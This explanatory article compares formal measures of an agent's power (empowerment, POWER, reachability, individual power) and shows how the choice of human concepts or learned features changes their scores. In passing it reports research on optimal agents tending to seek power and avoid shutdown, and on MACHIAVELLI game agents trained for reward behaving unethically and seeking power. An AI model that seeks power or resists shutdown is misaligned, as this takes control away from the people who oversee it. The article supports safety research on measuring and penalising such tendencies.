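# Measuring an AI agent's power: human concepts or the agent's own learned features

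## What a power measure is and where it needs a description of the world

A power measure is a formula that scores how much an agent could bring about from a given situation, regardless of what it actually does. The agent may be an animal, a person, a robot or software. Computer scientists first proposed such measures as a general motive for organisms and robots that have no particular task. Researchers in AI safety later used them to show that machines with very different goals would tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, to penalise a machine for needless damage, and to build assistants that widen a person's options without guessing what the person wants.

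Any such score depends on a rule for when two outcomes count as different. *Empowerment*, the 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv that introduced one of the best-known measures, illustrates this with a reader who can turn a page with the left or right hand. The two actions have the same result if only the page that lies open at the end matters, but different results if what the reader sees and feels while turning it also matters. The reader therefore has either no choice or one bit of choice, and nothing about the reader or the book determines which.

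### States, actions and rewards

Formal work on power mostly uses a simplified model of the world, the Markov decision process (MDP). Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition. Its main parts are easiest to see in a small case, such as a program that looks after a server:

- A set of states $S$, each a complete configuration of the world. The server has three: *plain* (backups exist and the log is a plain text file), *packed* (backups exist and the log is a compressed file) and *erased* (backups and log are both gone).
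- A set of actions $A$. The program can wait, convert the log, or erase everything.
- A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. On the server every probability is 0 or 1. Converting switches between *plain* and *packed*, erasing leads to *erased*, waiting changes nothing, and after an erasure no action has any effect.
- A reward function $R$, which assigns a number to each state and so expresses a goal.
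- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts $\gamma^t$ times its size.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the optimal value $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest expected discounted total reward that any policy can achieve from state $s$. Suppose the reward is 1 for every step with a compressed log and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The best policy from *plain* converts the log and then waits, which gives a value of $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. Every policy from *erased* gives 0.

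### Feature maps and state abstraction

A feature map is a function $\varphi$ that turns a full state of the world into the description a power measure uses. The measure treats states with the same description as one state. On the server, a map that records only whether the backups exist gives *plain* and *packed* the same description.

A state abstraction is a feature map that groups many detailed states into fewer coarse ones. Abel defines it as a function from the environment's true states to a set of abstract states, and gives the example of an agent that must walk down a wide, empty hallway to the exit. The full state has two coordinates, one along the hallway and one across it. Only progress towards the exit affects the best action, so the abstraction can drop the sideways coordinate and reduce a grid of $N \times M$ squares to $M$ rows.

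Once several squares are merged into one abstract state, that state and the action may no longer determine the probabilities of what comes next, because these can depend on which square the agent occupies. To build a complete MDP out of abstract states, Abel has to add weights that set how much each hidden square contributes. Calculating power entirely within the abstract world therefore requires such weights as well as a feature map. It is cleaner to use the full states for the dynamics and apply the feature map only to the outcomes, as the formulas below do.

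Abel's criteria for a good abstraction are also a poor fit for power measures. They require an abstraction to preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn, and speed up learning or planning. The first criterion presupposes a task, or at least a known family of tasks. An agent can ignore the sideways coordinate if its goal is to reach the exit. But a power measure covers many goals at once, possibly including standing by the left wall, so no single task determines which distinctions are safe to drop.

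### Four measures

Empowerment, the measure of Klyubin and colleagues, is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about later states. It treats the world as a communication channel with the actions at one end and a later sensor reading at the other:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; O_{t+n}), \qquad I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,p(y \mid x')}$$

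Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $O_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading $n$ steps later. The mutual information $I$ is the average number of bits an observer who sees only that reading learns about which sequence the agent chose. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent might use to choose its sequence, and it equals the capacity of the channel. When the actions fully determine the reading, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can reach. If the server program's sensor shows the full state, its empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits in *plain* and 0 in *erased*.

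Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in their survey *Empowerment* that the measure covers both an agent's control over its surroundings and its ability to sense that control. Klyubin and colleagues chose this deliberately. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the effect, it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues also remark that any function of what happens downstream of the actions can replace the momentary sensor reading, such as a sequence of readings or the contents of the agent's memory. The feature map $\varphi$ is one such function. With it, the outcome variable becomes $\varphi(S_{t+n})$, the description of the state $n$ steps later, and two action sequences that lead to the same description no longer count as different outcomes.

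Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals instead of information. Their measure, POWER, is the value an agent could attain on average over many possible reward functions, normalised:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

The formula takes the best the agent could do from state $s$ and averages it over reward functions drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. It subtracts the reward for the starting state because the agent has no control over already being there, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards for the server's three states are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From *plain*, the program can move to whichever state has the highest reward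 and stay there, so POWER is the expected maximum of three draws, 3/4. From *erased*, the program has no choice of state, so POWER is the expected value of a single draw, 1/2. In this example, an agent without any options therefore has an empowerment of 0 but a POWER of 1/2.

In POWER, rewards should be assigned to the feature map's descriptions of states. Turner and colleagues give every state its own reward, so *plain* and *packed* receive separate draws although they differ only in the format of a log. With a feature map, the reward becomes $R(s) = r(\varphi(s))$, with one draw for each description. The choice of reward distribution has a large effect either way. A distribution that rewards only the shutdown state gives that state the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove comparisons that hold for most distributions, where "most" is counted over the ways of reassigning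 rewards among states, which again requires a list of states.

They also object that empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon $n$. In one of their small worlds, the score switches back and forth as $n$ alternates between even and odd, and never settles.

Reachability is simpler. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

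$$\mathcal{R}(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The more steps the agent needs, the lower the number. With $\gamma_r = 1$ it is the highest probability of ever arriving. To penalise side effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's present state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$, for instance the one that would have come about had the agent done nothing, and average the losses over all states:

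$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(\mathcal{R}(s';y) - \mathcal{R}(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

If the server program erases everything, two of the three states become permanently unreachable, and with $\gamma_r = 1$ the penalty is 2/3. The penalty compares reachability state by state, so it captures losses that empowerment can miss. In one of the paper's examples, an agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Empowerment could stay the same, since the agent may be able to reach as many outcomes as before, but it can no longer reach the outcomes that involved the sushi.

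A feature map changes both the targets $y$ and their number $|S|$. The agent now has to reach some state that fits a given description, and the average is over descriptions instead of states. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to avoid predefined state features because they thought these require a lot of human input and are unlikely to scale to complex environments. Their average avoids them by weighting every state equally. They concede that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

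Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, wanted a measure of the power of people, which an AI system could then try to protect. They criticise empowerment for lacking a clear interpretation in terms of goals. In their framework a goal $g$ is a set of states, those in which the person has what they want, and a person's power takes two steps to calculate:

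$$C^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C^g(s')\big] & \text{if } s \notin g \end{cases} \qquad\qquad I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} C^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

$C^g(s)$ is the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted by $\gamma_h for every step it takes, and it is 0 if the process ends without the goal. It uses a model of how the person would actually behave if they had that goal, mistakes included, whereas the other three measures assume the best possible policy. Individual power $I_h(s)$ is the base-2 logarithm of the sum, over all possible goals, of $C^g(s)$ raised to an exponent $\zeta$ greater than 1.

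Without discounting, someone who can choose for certain among $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, just as with empowerment. The exponent $\zeta$ matters when outcomes are uncertain, and Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta = 2$. With that exponent, a person who can pick either of two outcomes for sure has $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit, and a person for whom a coin toss decides between the same two has $\log_2(\tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = -1$ bit. They interpret the negative score as the mirror image of the positive one, with nature holding all the power instead of the person. The two measures are still closely related. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment in a one-step choice with one goal per final state, an exponent of 1 and a perfectly rational person.

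In Heitzig and Potham's formula, the feature map $\varphi$ determines the set of goals $\mathcal{G}$. If $\varphi$ merges *plain* and *packed*, $\mathcal{G}$ cannot include the goal of a compressed log. They acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the score, because some goals come in many more variations than others. As one remedy they consider making every state a goal, but the score then depends on how someone chose to define the states.

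### Where the features can come from

An ontology here is the set of things and properties that a person or system uses to describe the world. People's ontologies consist of human concepts, which are distinctions they can name and apply, such as "the backups exist". A trained neural network describes its inputs with latent features, which are internal quantities that it computes and that nobody defined in advance. Each of these may or may not correspond to a human concept. A feature map can use either human concepts or latent features, and it can come from three sources.

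The designer can name the variables. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) does this in a grid world where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and a helper can move the blocks. The score is the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of the blocks and the person across 1,000 sampled futures, so only their positions count. When blocks hemmed the person in at the centre of the grid, a helper that raised this score got the person to the goal in every trial, while a helper that tried to infer the goal from among all the squares succeeded in half. Naming the variables was not enough in the second experiment, a game of landing a spacecraft, because the state varies continuously and counting distinct states becomes meaningless. Du and colleagues instead used the variance of the final states, which depends on the units of each variable as well as on the choice of variables.

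The features can also come from the agent being measured. An evaluator would record the latent features of the agent's network and count two outcomes as different when those features differ. Klyubin and colleagues already suggested a similar idea, that the agent's memory could serve as the outcome variable.

The features that describe the world can also come from a separate encoder, a model other than the measured agent. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) describes one such method, EELMA, for agents that read and write text. Two encoder networks turn observations and actions into short lists of numbers, which EELMA uses to estimate how much information the actions carry about later observations. Differently worded texts with the same meaning get similar numbers, so a change of phrasing alone barely counts as a new outcome. In the paper's tests, the estimates agreed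 closely with direct calculation. But the encoders are not part of the agent, so the similar numbers they give two texts aren't evidence that the agent's own network represents those texts similarly.

Outside toy worlds, both options have problems. Nobody can write down all the states of a real company's computer systems, so a forecast of what an agent could bring about has to come from a learned model, perhaps the agent's own, and that model's variables have no labels. To score control over whether the backups exist, an evaluator must first find out where, or whether, the model represents this, and may fail. The agent's latent features can be recorded without that search, but they may respond strongly to the format of a log and hardly at all to the loss of the backups. The score would then measure something people have no reason to care about.

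There are four main ways to respond. The first is to use only human concepts, because a power score is useful only if people can understand and check the outcomes it counts. The second is to use features the agent has learned, which are available at scale and may cover distinctions that no designer would think to list. The third is to measure the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals, without describing states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) does this with attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing that ability, even when the goals are random. The fourth is to keep both human concepts and learned features and try to translate between them, by finding what in the system's model of the world corresponds to a given human concept. This task is called ontology identification.

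## How the choice of features changes the measured power

The four responses disagree about where a feature map should come from. The disagreement matters because the same choice can score two or three times as high under one reasonable map as under another. The calculations below use features that a designer has named, but the results would be the same for features that a network has learned.

### One choice under four descriptions

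Suppose the program that looks after the server can make one last change before an engineer disconnects it. It can keep or delete the backups, and leave the log as plain text or as a compressed file. The program can bring about any of the four final states with certainty, and the server then stays in that state.

An evaluator could describe the final state in several ways:

- *Four states* gives each final state its own description.
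- *Backups only* records whether the backups exist and ignores the log.
- *Four states and a light* also records the colour of a status light, which the program can set to green or blue.
- *Four states and a coin* also records whether the server's session number is even or odd, which a random number generator settles like a fair coin toss.

| Feature map | Descriptions | Empowerment | Individual power | POWER |
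|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Backups only | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Four states and a light | 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Four states and a coin | 8 | 2 bits | 1 bit | ≈ 0.71 |

Individual power here uses an exponent of 2, no discounting, and one goal for each description. For POWER, each description gets an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

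Without the coin, every outcome is certain, so empowerment and individual power both equal $\log_2 k$, where $k$ is the number of descriptions the program can choose from.

For POWER, let $M$ be the highest of the $k$ rewards. The best policy moves to that outcome and collects $M$ on every later step, which is worth $\gamma M + \gamma^2 M + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}M$. The fraction at the front of the POWER formula cancels this factor and leaves the expected value of $M$. All $k$ draws lie below $x$ with probability $x^k$, so

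$$\mathbb{E}[M] = \int_0^1 (1 - x^k)\,dx = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With the coin, there are eight descriptions in four pairs. The program chooses a pair, and the coin flip determines which description in that pair occurs. An observer who sees the result can still tell which of the four actions the program took, so empowerment stays at 2 bits. Individual power falls to $\log_2\big(8 \times (\tfrac12)^2\big) = 1$, because the program can attain each of the eight goals with probability only 1/2.

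POWER falls as well. Each action is now worth the average of two rewards, and averages lie closer to 1/2 than single draws do. Such an average is at most $m$ with probability $F(m) = 2m^2$ up to $m = \tfrac12$, and $F(m) = 1 - 2(1-m)^2$ above that. The best of four averages therefore has the expected value

$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - F(m)^4\big)\,dm \approx 0.712.$$

The light affects all three measures. Each additional light would add one bit to empowerment and to individual power, without limit. A language agent's choice of wording can raise its measured power in the same way as a very large number of lights, so EELMA's encoders need to give paraphrases similar numbers.

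POWER also rises with every light, but Turner and colleagues prove that it can never exceed the expected highest reward among all states, which is below 1 for these rewards. Near this limit, real losses barely change POWER. With ten lights, there are 4,096 descriptions and POWER is about 0.9998. If the program then loses its access to the backups, the number of descriptions halves, but POWER falls by only 0.0002. Without any lights, the same loss would lower POWER from 0.80 to 0.67. Empowerment falls by exactly one bit in both cases.

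Empowerment stays at 2 bits however many coins an evaluator adds to the description, but individual power and POWER fall. With ten coins, individual power is −8 bits and POWER is about 0.51, barely above the 0.5 of an agent with no choice, even though the program still has complete control over the backups and the log.

For individual power, the effects of both details follow from one of the axioms from which Heitzig and Potham derive their formula. The axiom requires the power in two games to add up if the games run side by side without affecting each other and every goal combines a goal from one game with a goal from the other. The light and the coin are separate games, worth 1 bit and −1 bit respectively.

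Setting the exponent to 1 would cancel the reduction in power caused by the coin, since $\log_2(8 \times \tfrac12) = 2$. But the exponent must be above 1 to meet another requirement on the measure, that reliable attainment should count for more than uncertain attainment. The other remedy is to leave the coin out of the goals, which means choosing a coarser feature map. A coarser map can therefore raise individual power. It can also raise POWER, but never empowerment, because discarding part of an outcome cannot add information about the actions that led to it.

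What the agent knows can change its measured POWER in the same way as the choice of features. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, though it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, an agent can end up in any of five places, but the way to two of them is hidden in an astronomically long list of actions. With uniform rewards, an agent that hasn't found those two scores 3/4, and an agent that knows the way to all five scores 5/6. Suppose the evaluator's feature map merges the two hidden places with a third. The agent that knows the way to all five then also scores 3/4, so you can't tell from the score alone whether the agent's knowledge or the feature map is limited.

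### When two positions change places

These shifts would be harmless if they still ranked situations by power in the same order. Suppose that in position A, the program can save the log in any of four file formats but has no access to the backups, which remain safe. In position B, it can keep or delete the backups but cannot change the log's format.

| Feature map | Empowerment in A | Empowerment in B | POWER in A | POWER in B |
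|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates every format and the state of the backups | 2 bits | 1 bit | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Records only the state of the backups | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Individual power equals empowerment here because every outcome is certain. An evaluator with time to supervise only one of the two positions would pick A under the finer map and B under the coarser one. The ranking of A and B reverses under all three formulas, so switching formulas does not avoid this.

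Some comparisons hold under every feature map. In a world without chance, position A has at least as much empowerment as position B under every map if A offers all the outcomes that B offers, or if B offers only one. In all other cases, some map gives B more empowerment, because B offers at least two outcomes, including some outcome $x$ that A lacks. A map that records only whether $x$ happened gives A 0 bits and B 1 bit. A permanently shut-down agent has a single outcome, so no map gives it more empowerment than a running agent. But whether a program that can reformat logs has more empowerment than one that can delete backups depends on the map.

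The reversal can be as large as one likes, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026). In their example, a robot controls the interface through which a person acts, and the person has three time steps and one of four possible goals. The robot can choose between two settings:

- With the *switchboard*, the robot blocks the way to every goal, and at each step the person can flip one of seven switches or none. That makes eight options at each of three steps, so empowerment is $3 \log_2 8 = 9$ bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the whole sequence of states, not only the last one.
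- With the *working interface*, the switches are dead, but the person can reach any of the four goals. They can do so at the first, second or third step, or not at all, which makes $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ different sequences. Empowerment is $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits.

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switchboard, where the person can achieve nothing they might want. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues expect this problem in any rich environment because people's goals are coarse. For example, we care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies.

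Individual power correctly ranks the working interface above the switchboard in this example, but only because the list of goals leaves out the switches. It is 2 bits with the working interface and minus infinity with the switchboard, where the person can attain none of the four goals. If the list also had a goal for every pattern the switches can show, the switchboard would score $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, because the person can produce 64 patterns in three steps. The working interface would score $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, for the four original goals and the one pattern the dead switches already show. Individual power would then rank the switchboard first, as empowerment does. Someone therefore has to decide that the switches don't matter before applying the formula.

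The choice of formula still matters when the feature map is agreed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a goal, so there was no irrelevant detail. They ranked the states of each environment once by empowerment and once by a quantity that rises strictly with individual power (here with an exponent of 1). The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

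### Features and the tendency to seek power

The choice of features also affects the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power, because the number of goals that do so depends on which outcomes are listed.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier theorems to agents that are not optimal. It illustrates the count with a version of the video game Pac-Man that has three outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, cherry and apple. A fruit gets the highest value in four of them, so two thirds of the assignments favour staying alive.

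If the outcomes are described only as "dead" or "alive", there are two ways to assign them different values, and one favours death. Turner noted in a footnote to his work on such features that a trivial description of this kind tends to produce a ratio of 1 to 1, even where the raw states would favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more. Finer descriptions can change the count just as much. If goals can depend on an agent's entire history of actions and observations, the tendency to favour survival disappears.

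Designers rarely set rewards state by state and instead reward things they can observe, such as points, touchdowns or a solved puzzle. Most reassignments of raw rewards would produce goals that nobody would specify. Counting over the weights of a few features is therefore more realistic, but it can weaken the result considerably. Turner and Tadepalli consider the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with traps and treasure, and ask whether an agent will leave the first room within 1,000 steps. If every possible final screen has its own reward, the screens that the agent can reach only by leaving vastly outnumber the others, and so do the reward assignments that favour leaving.

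When the agent is rewarded only for the items it holds at the end, the ratio Turner and Tadepalli establish is much smaller. An agent that stays in the first room can end with a key or nothing, while one that explores three more rooms can also end with a sword, with or without the key. They argue that if training produces an agent that stays, the key must carry more weight than the sword, and that swapping the two weights will then produce an agent that leaves. This shows only that at least as many weight assignments favour leaving as staying. The argument also requires a training method that can find the other rooms. An agent trained with DQN, an older method, never leaves the first room, whatever the weights.

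Features can also strengthen the tendency. In Turner's example, an agent starts in the middle of a gridworld, a small map of squares, and tries to maximise its long-run average reward, so only the square where it finally settles matters. It can settle on an unmarked square or a triangle on the left, or on an unmarked square, a circle or a star on the right.

If every square has its own reward, the theorems guarantee that at least half of all permutations favour going right. When the five rewards all differ, the best square is on the right in three fifths of the permutations. The guarantee is lower because it depends only on how many complete, separate copies of the left side fit into the right side. With two squares on the left and three on the right, one copy fits, so the guaranteed share is $1/(1+1)$.

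Next, suppose the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, with one weight each for triangle, circle and star. The unmarked squares on both sides now have the same description and a reward of 0, so they no longer distinguish left from right. There is one shape on the left and two on the right. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 in some order, the agent goes left in the two orders that give the triangle the highest weight and right in the other four. The guaranteed share rises from one half to two thirds, although the squares and the agent's movements have not changed.

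Using coordinates as features can remove the guarantee altogether. In another of Turner's maps, the agent starts at (0, 0) and the reward is a weighted sum of its two coordinates. If it goes left it can settle at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and if it goes right it can settle at (1, 0) or (1, 1). The two sides are mirror images, so neither would have an advantage if each square had a separate reward. But if both weights are −1, going left earns up to 2 per step, while going right earns at best −1. Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so every permutation of this reward function favours going left. Other weights favour going right, and a distribution of weights that is symmetric around zero would favour both directions equally, but there is no longer a result that holds for the permutations of every reward function.

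The shapes and the signed coordinates differ in how they fit the symmetry of the map. In his dissertation, Turner states a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. Let $F$ be a table with one column for each state, listing that state's features. Let $P_{\text{state}}$ be a swap of states that turns every option on the left into an option on the right, and let $P_{\text{feature}}$ be a swap of features. The condition is that some feature swap satisfies

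$$P_{\text{feature}}\,F = F\,P_{\text{state}}.$$

Swapping the states and then reading off the features must give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping the features. In mathematical terms, the two operations must commute. If $a$ is an option on the left, then $P_{\text{feature}}Fa = F(P_{\text{state}}\,a)$, which is the feature description of an option on the right. The right side therefore contains a copy of the left side in terms of features as well as states, and the earlier theorems apply.

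The shape features meet this condition. Swapping the triangle's square with the circle's square gives an agent that stood on the triangle the feature "circle". Reading off "triangle" first and then swapping the two labels also gives "circle". Signed coordinates do not meet the condition. The state swap takes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but reading off (−1, 0) first and then exchanging the two coordinates gives (0, −1). Reordering the features cannot produce (1, 0) because it never changes a sign.

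The signs of the weights can matter in less artificial cases too. Turner sketches an agent for the strategy game *StarCraft II* whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If at least one weight is positive, the agent learns to gather that resource and so to stay in the game. If all the weights are negative, it learns to get rid of its resources and is then indifferent to losing. So whether most goals favour gaining power depends on which weights a designer might plausibly choose, which has to be determined empirically and can't be derived from the game's symmetry.

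All of these counts rely on the assumption that a reward function describes what the agent wants. Turner has since rejected that assumption, and now considers his analysis of reward features correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. His paper with Tadepalli already includes the caveat that reward in reinforcement learning changes the network and influences how it generalises, but does not ensure that the trained agent will pursue reward in new situations.

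The counting argument could still apply to the goals an agent actually acquires. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable agent may pursue goals it represents internally in terms of its own model of the world, and that different reward settings would produce different goals. In that case, how strong the tendency to seek power is would depend on the features in the agent's model, which may differ from those the designer used to write the reward.

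## The case for human concepts

A power score that counted only the distinctions people make would leave out status lights and dead switches. Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues designed the reachability penalty to work without predefined features, but she has since come to doubt that a measure can be useful without any information about what people care about.

### Irrelevant factors

A measure is value-agnostic if it uses no information about human preferences. Krakovna's greatest concern is that, in the real world, such measures would mostly reflect things nobody cares about, such as heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. If designers drew an agent's auxiliary goals at random, she argues, most of those goals would reward particular configurations of air molecules.

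For example, suppose the server's full state consists of eleven yes-or-no facts: whether the backups exist, and whether each of ten microscopic spots on the disk has worn down. The program can delete the backups and wear down any combination of spots, but it can't undo either. At the start, all $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ states are reachable. The program then does a harmless job that also wears down all ten spots. Only two states remain reachable, one with backups and one without, so the reachability penalty (without discounting) is 2,046/2,048, or about 0.9990. If the program also deletes the backups, the penalty is 2,047/2,048, or about 0.9995.

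The penalty barely differs between a routine job and a disaster. With a feature map that records only the backups, the penalty is 0 for the routine job and 1/2 for the deletion. Krakovna expects the same problem at full scale, where a penalty that doesn't distinguish low impact from high impact would apply to both, so designers could make the agent safe only by making it much less useful.

Human concepts also help when the environment is chaotic. Every action, including doing nothing, leads to a future with different microscopic details, so an agent can never restore an exact earlier state. But the goal of having an intact vase makes sense in all of these futures, and breaking the vase makes it harder to achieve in each.

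Limiting what an agent perceives can remove irrelevant factors without asking what people want. An agent that can't see air molecules will treat two rooms that differ only in their air molecules as the same, as people do. Krakovna objects that people also fail to perceive some things that matter a great deal to them, such as poisonous gas. An agent with only human senses would treat a room full of such gas as identical to a safe one. The feature map therefore has to be based on what people care about, including things they can't perceive.

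Krakovna proposes choosing auxiliary goals that reward a broad sample of the things people care about, and relying on generalisation for the rest. She wants building the measure to be easier than teaching a machine everything people value, and she thinks choosing such a sample probably would be. She does not regard value-agnosticism as important in itself. Some of the information may be available without extra work, since one existing method infers preferences from how people have left their surroundings. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care not to break it.

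In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she said that a measure of impact probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful, and credited the point to the researcher Rohin Shah. Preferences could enter through the representation on which the measure is defined, through weights on the outcomes the agent can reach, or both. She was unsure whether this would be easier than learning human values in general, but she saw a possible advantage in a separate, explicit term for what the agent should leave alone, because people could inspect it. In reply to the original argument, Turner said that AUP need not refer to states of the world at all.

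### The bucket of water

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. A robot has to cross a shallow pool. At the edge stands a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool, and the fastest route involves kicking the bucket in. Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about:

- If only the quantity of water matters, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool.
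- If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring the water takes a lot of difficult work.
- If it is the water from the last bath that a woman's beloved husband took before he died, nothing the robot does can bring it back.

The bucket, the pool and the robot's abilities can be the same in all three cases. A formula that takes only these as inputs would then return the same score each time, but the right answer differs. The formula must therefore also take some information about people as input.

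Almost every action permanently rules out something that some possible goal would value, so a robot that avoided all such losses would never act. Sometimes the robot should kick the bucket instead of walking around it, and only human preferences determine when.

Critics of Armstrong's argument have looked for a physical substitute. One suggestion was to count an effect as significant if it predictably changes what happens to a large amount of energy. That works if the salt balance keeps a nuclear reactor from exploding, but it fails for the bathwater because the widow's grief involves very little energy. Another suggestion was to base the measure on arbitrary goals. Losing an expensive mixture would hinder many possible goals, roughly in proportion to the cost of replacing it, so the measure would protect expensive mixtures more than cheap ones. This handles the industrial case well but not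 the bathwater, which has no economic use.

A designer can also bring in preferences without meaning to. If the robot's model of the world doesn't include salt, the robot can't protect anyone's interest in the salt balance. Armstrong accepts this as an instance of his own argument that a measure of impact needs some human preferences but not all of them. People with very different values can still agree that an action had little impact. Krakovna told AXRP that she wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example, though she accepted its conclusion.

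### Whose power to measure

Measuring people's power requires even more human concepts than measuring a machine's. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), Turner, writing under a pen name, describes impact on people as a change in their ability to get what they want. Issa Rice argued in a comment on the essay that, to judge such impact, an AI system needs a detailed understanding of human values and of the ontology people use. Without that understanding, it would either do nothing, to avoid causing harm, or make many mistakes.

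Rice counted this against Turner's approach, because if designers first have to teach the system human values, it is unclear what a measure of impact adds. Matthew Barnett answered that choosing auxiliary goals tolerates more error than specifying the agent's main goal. An agent that skillfully pursues a slightly wrong main goal might cause a catastrophe, but slightly wrong auxiliary goals may still give a usable penalty. He cited experiments with AUP in which agents tended to stay able to pursue the correct goal even when it was not among the auxiliary goals.

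The measure also has to specify what counts as part of a person. One critic of plans to have AI maximise human empowerment noted that a world model could represent a human as a collection of atoms, a mechanism that keeps its internal chemistry in balance, or a unit that includes clothes and a phone. Each choice gives a different set of "actions" and so a different score. For example, suppose a woman can open or close a door but can't operate her phone, which can send any of eight messages. Her empowerment is 1 bit if the agent is the woman alone, and 4 bits if the agent is the woman and her phone together. If the phone counts as part of her, software that took it over could raise her measured power without giving her any new choices.

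The critic later conceded that an AI trained in an environment like our ancestors' might well draw the boundary around a person much as we do, and that different systems may agree more on what it means to empower someone than on human values. But the critic still thought social power was closely tied to human instincts.

### Named resources and human labels

Researchers who take this approach list the kinds of power that matter and have people or language models decide when each one occurs. Most of the resulting benchmarks score what an agent does or helps with, so they are not power measures in the strict sense, but a strict measure could take its outcomes from their lists.

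An influential early example is MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a menu of actions. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the benchmark's definition of power as the ability to influence the state of the world. It has four sources: physical energy, money, influence on the well-being of others, and influence on social status. Each scene $c$ carries a number $I_u(c)$ for each source $u$, and the agent's score is the total over a playthrough, averaged over $k$ playthroughs:

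$$\mathrm{Power}(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sum_{u}\;\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} I_u(c_{i,t})$$

Here $c_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th scene of playthrough $i$, which has $n_i$ scenes. The formula adds the four sources without weights, so one unit of money counts as much as one unit of social influence, and the result depends on the scales annotators use to rate them. Mujtaba and colleagues used reference labels that combine the annotations of multiple experts.

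According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), the benchmark's main finding is that agents trained only for reward achieved their goals best and behaved unethically most often. Mujtaba and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the labels, with an average accuracy of 89%, and used them to influence such agents' choices. Across ten games, agents trained only for reward had an average power score of 164, where an agent acting at random scores 100. Giving the classifiers and the original agent equal weight reduced the power score to 96 but also cut average game points from 29.7 to 15.6.

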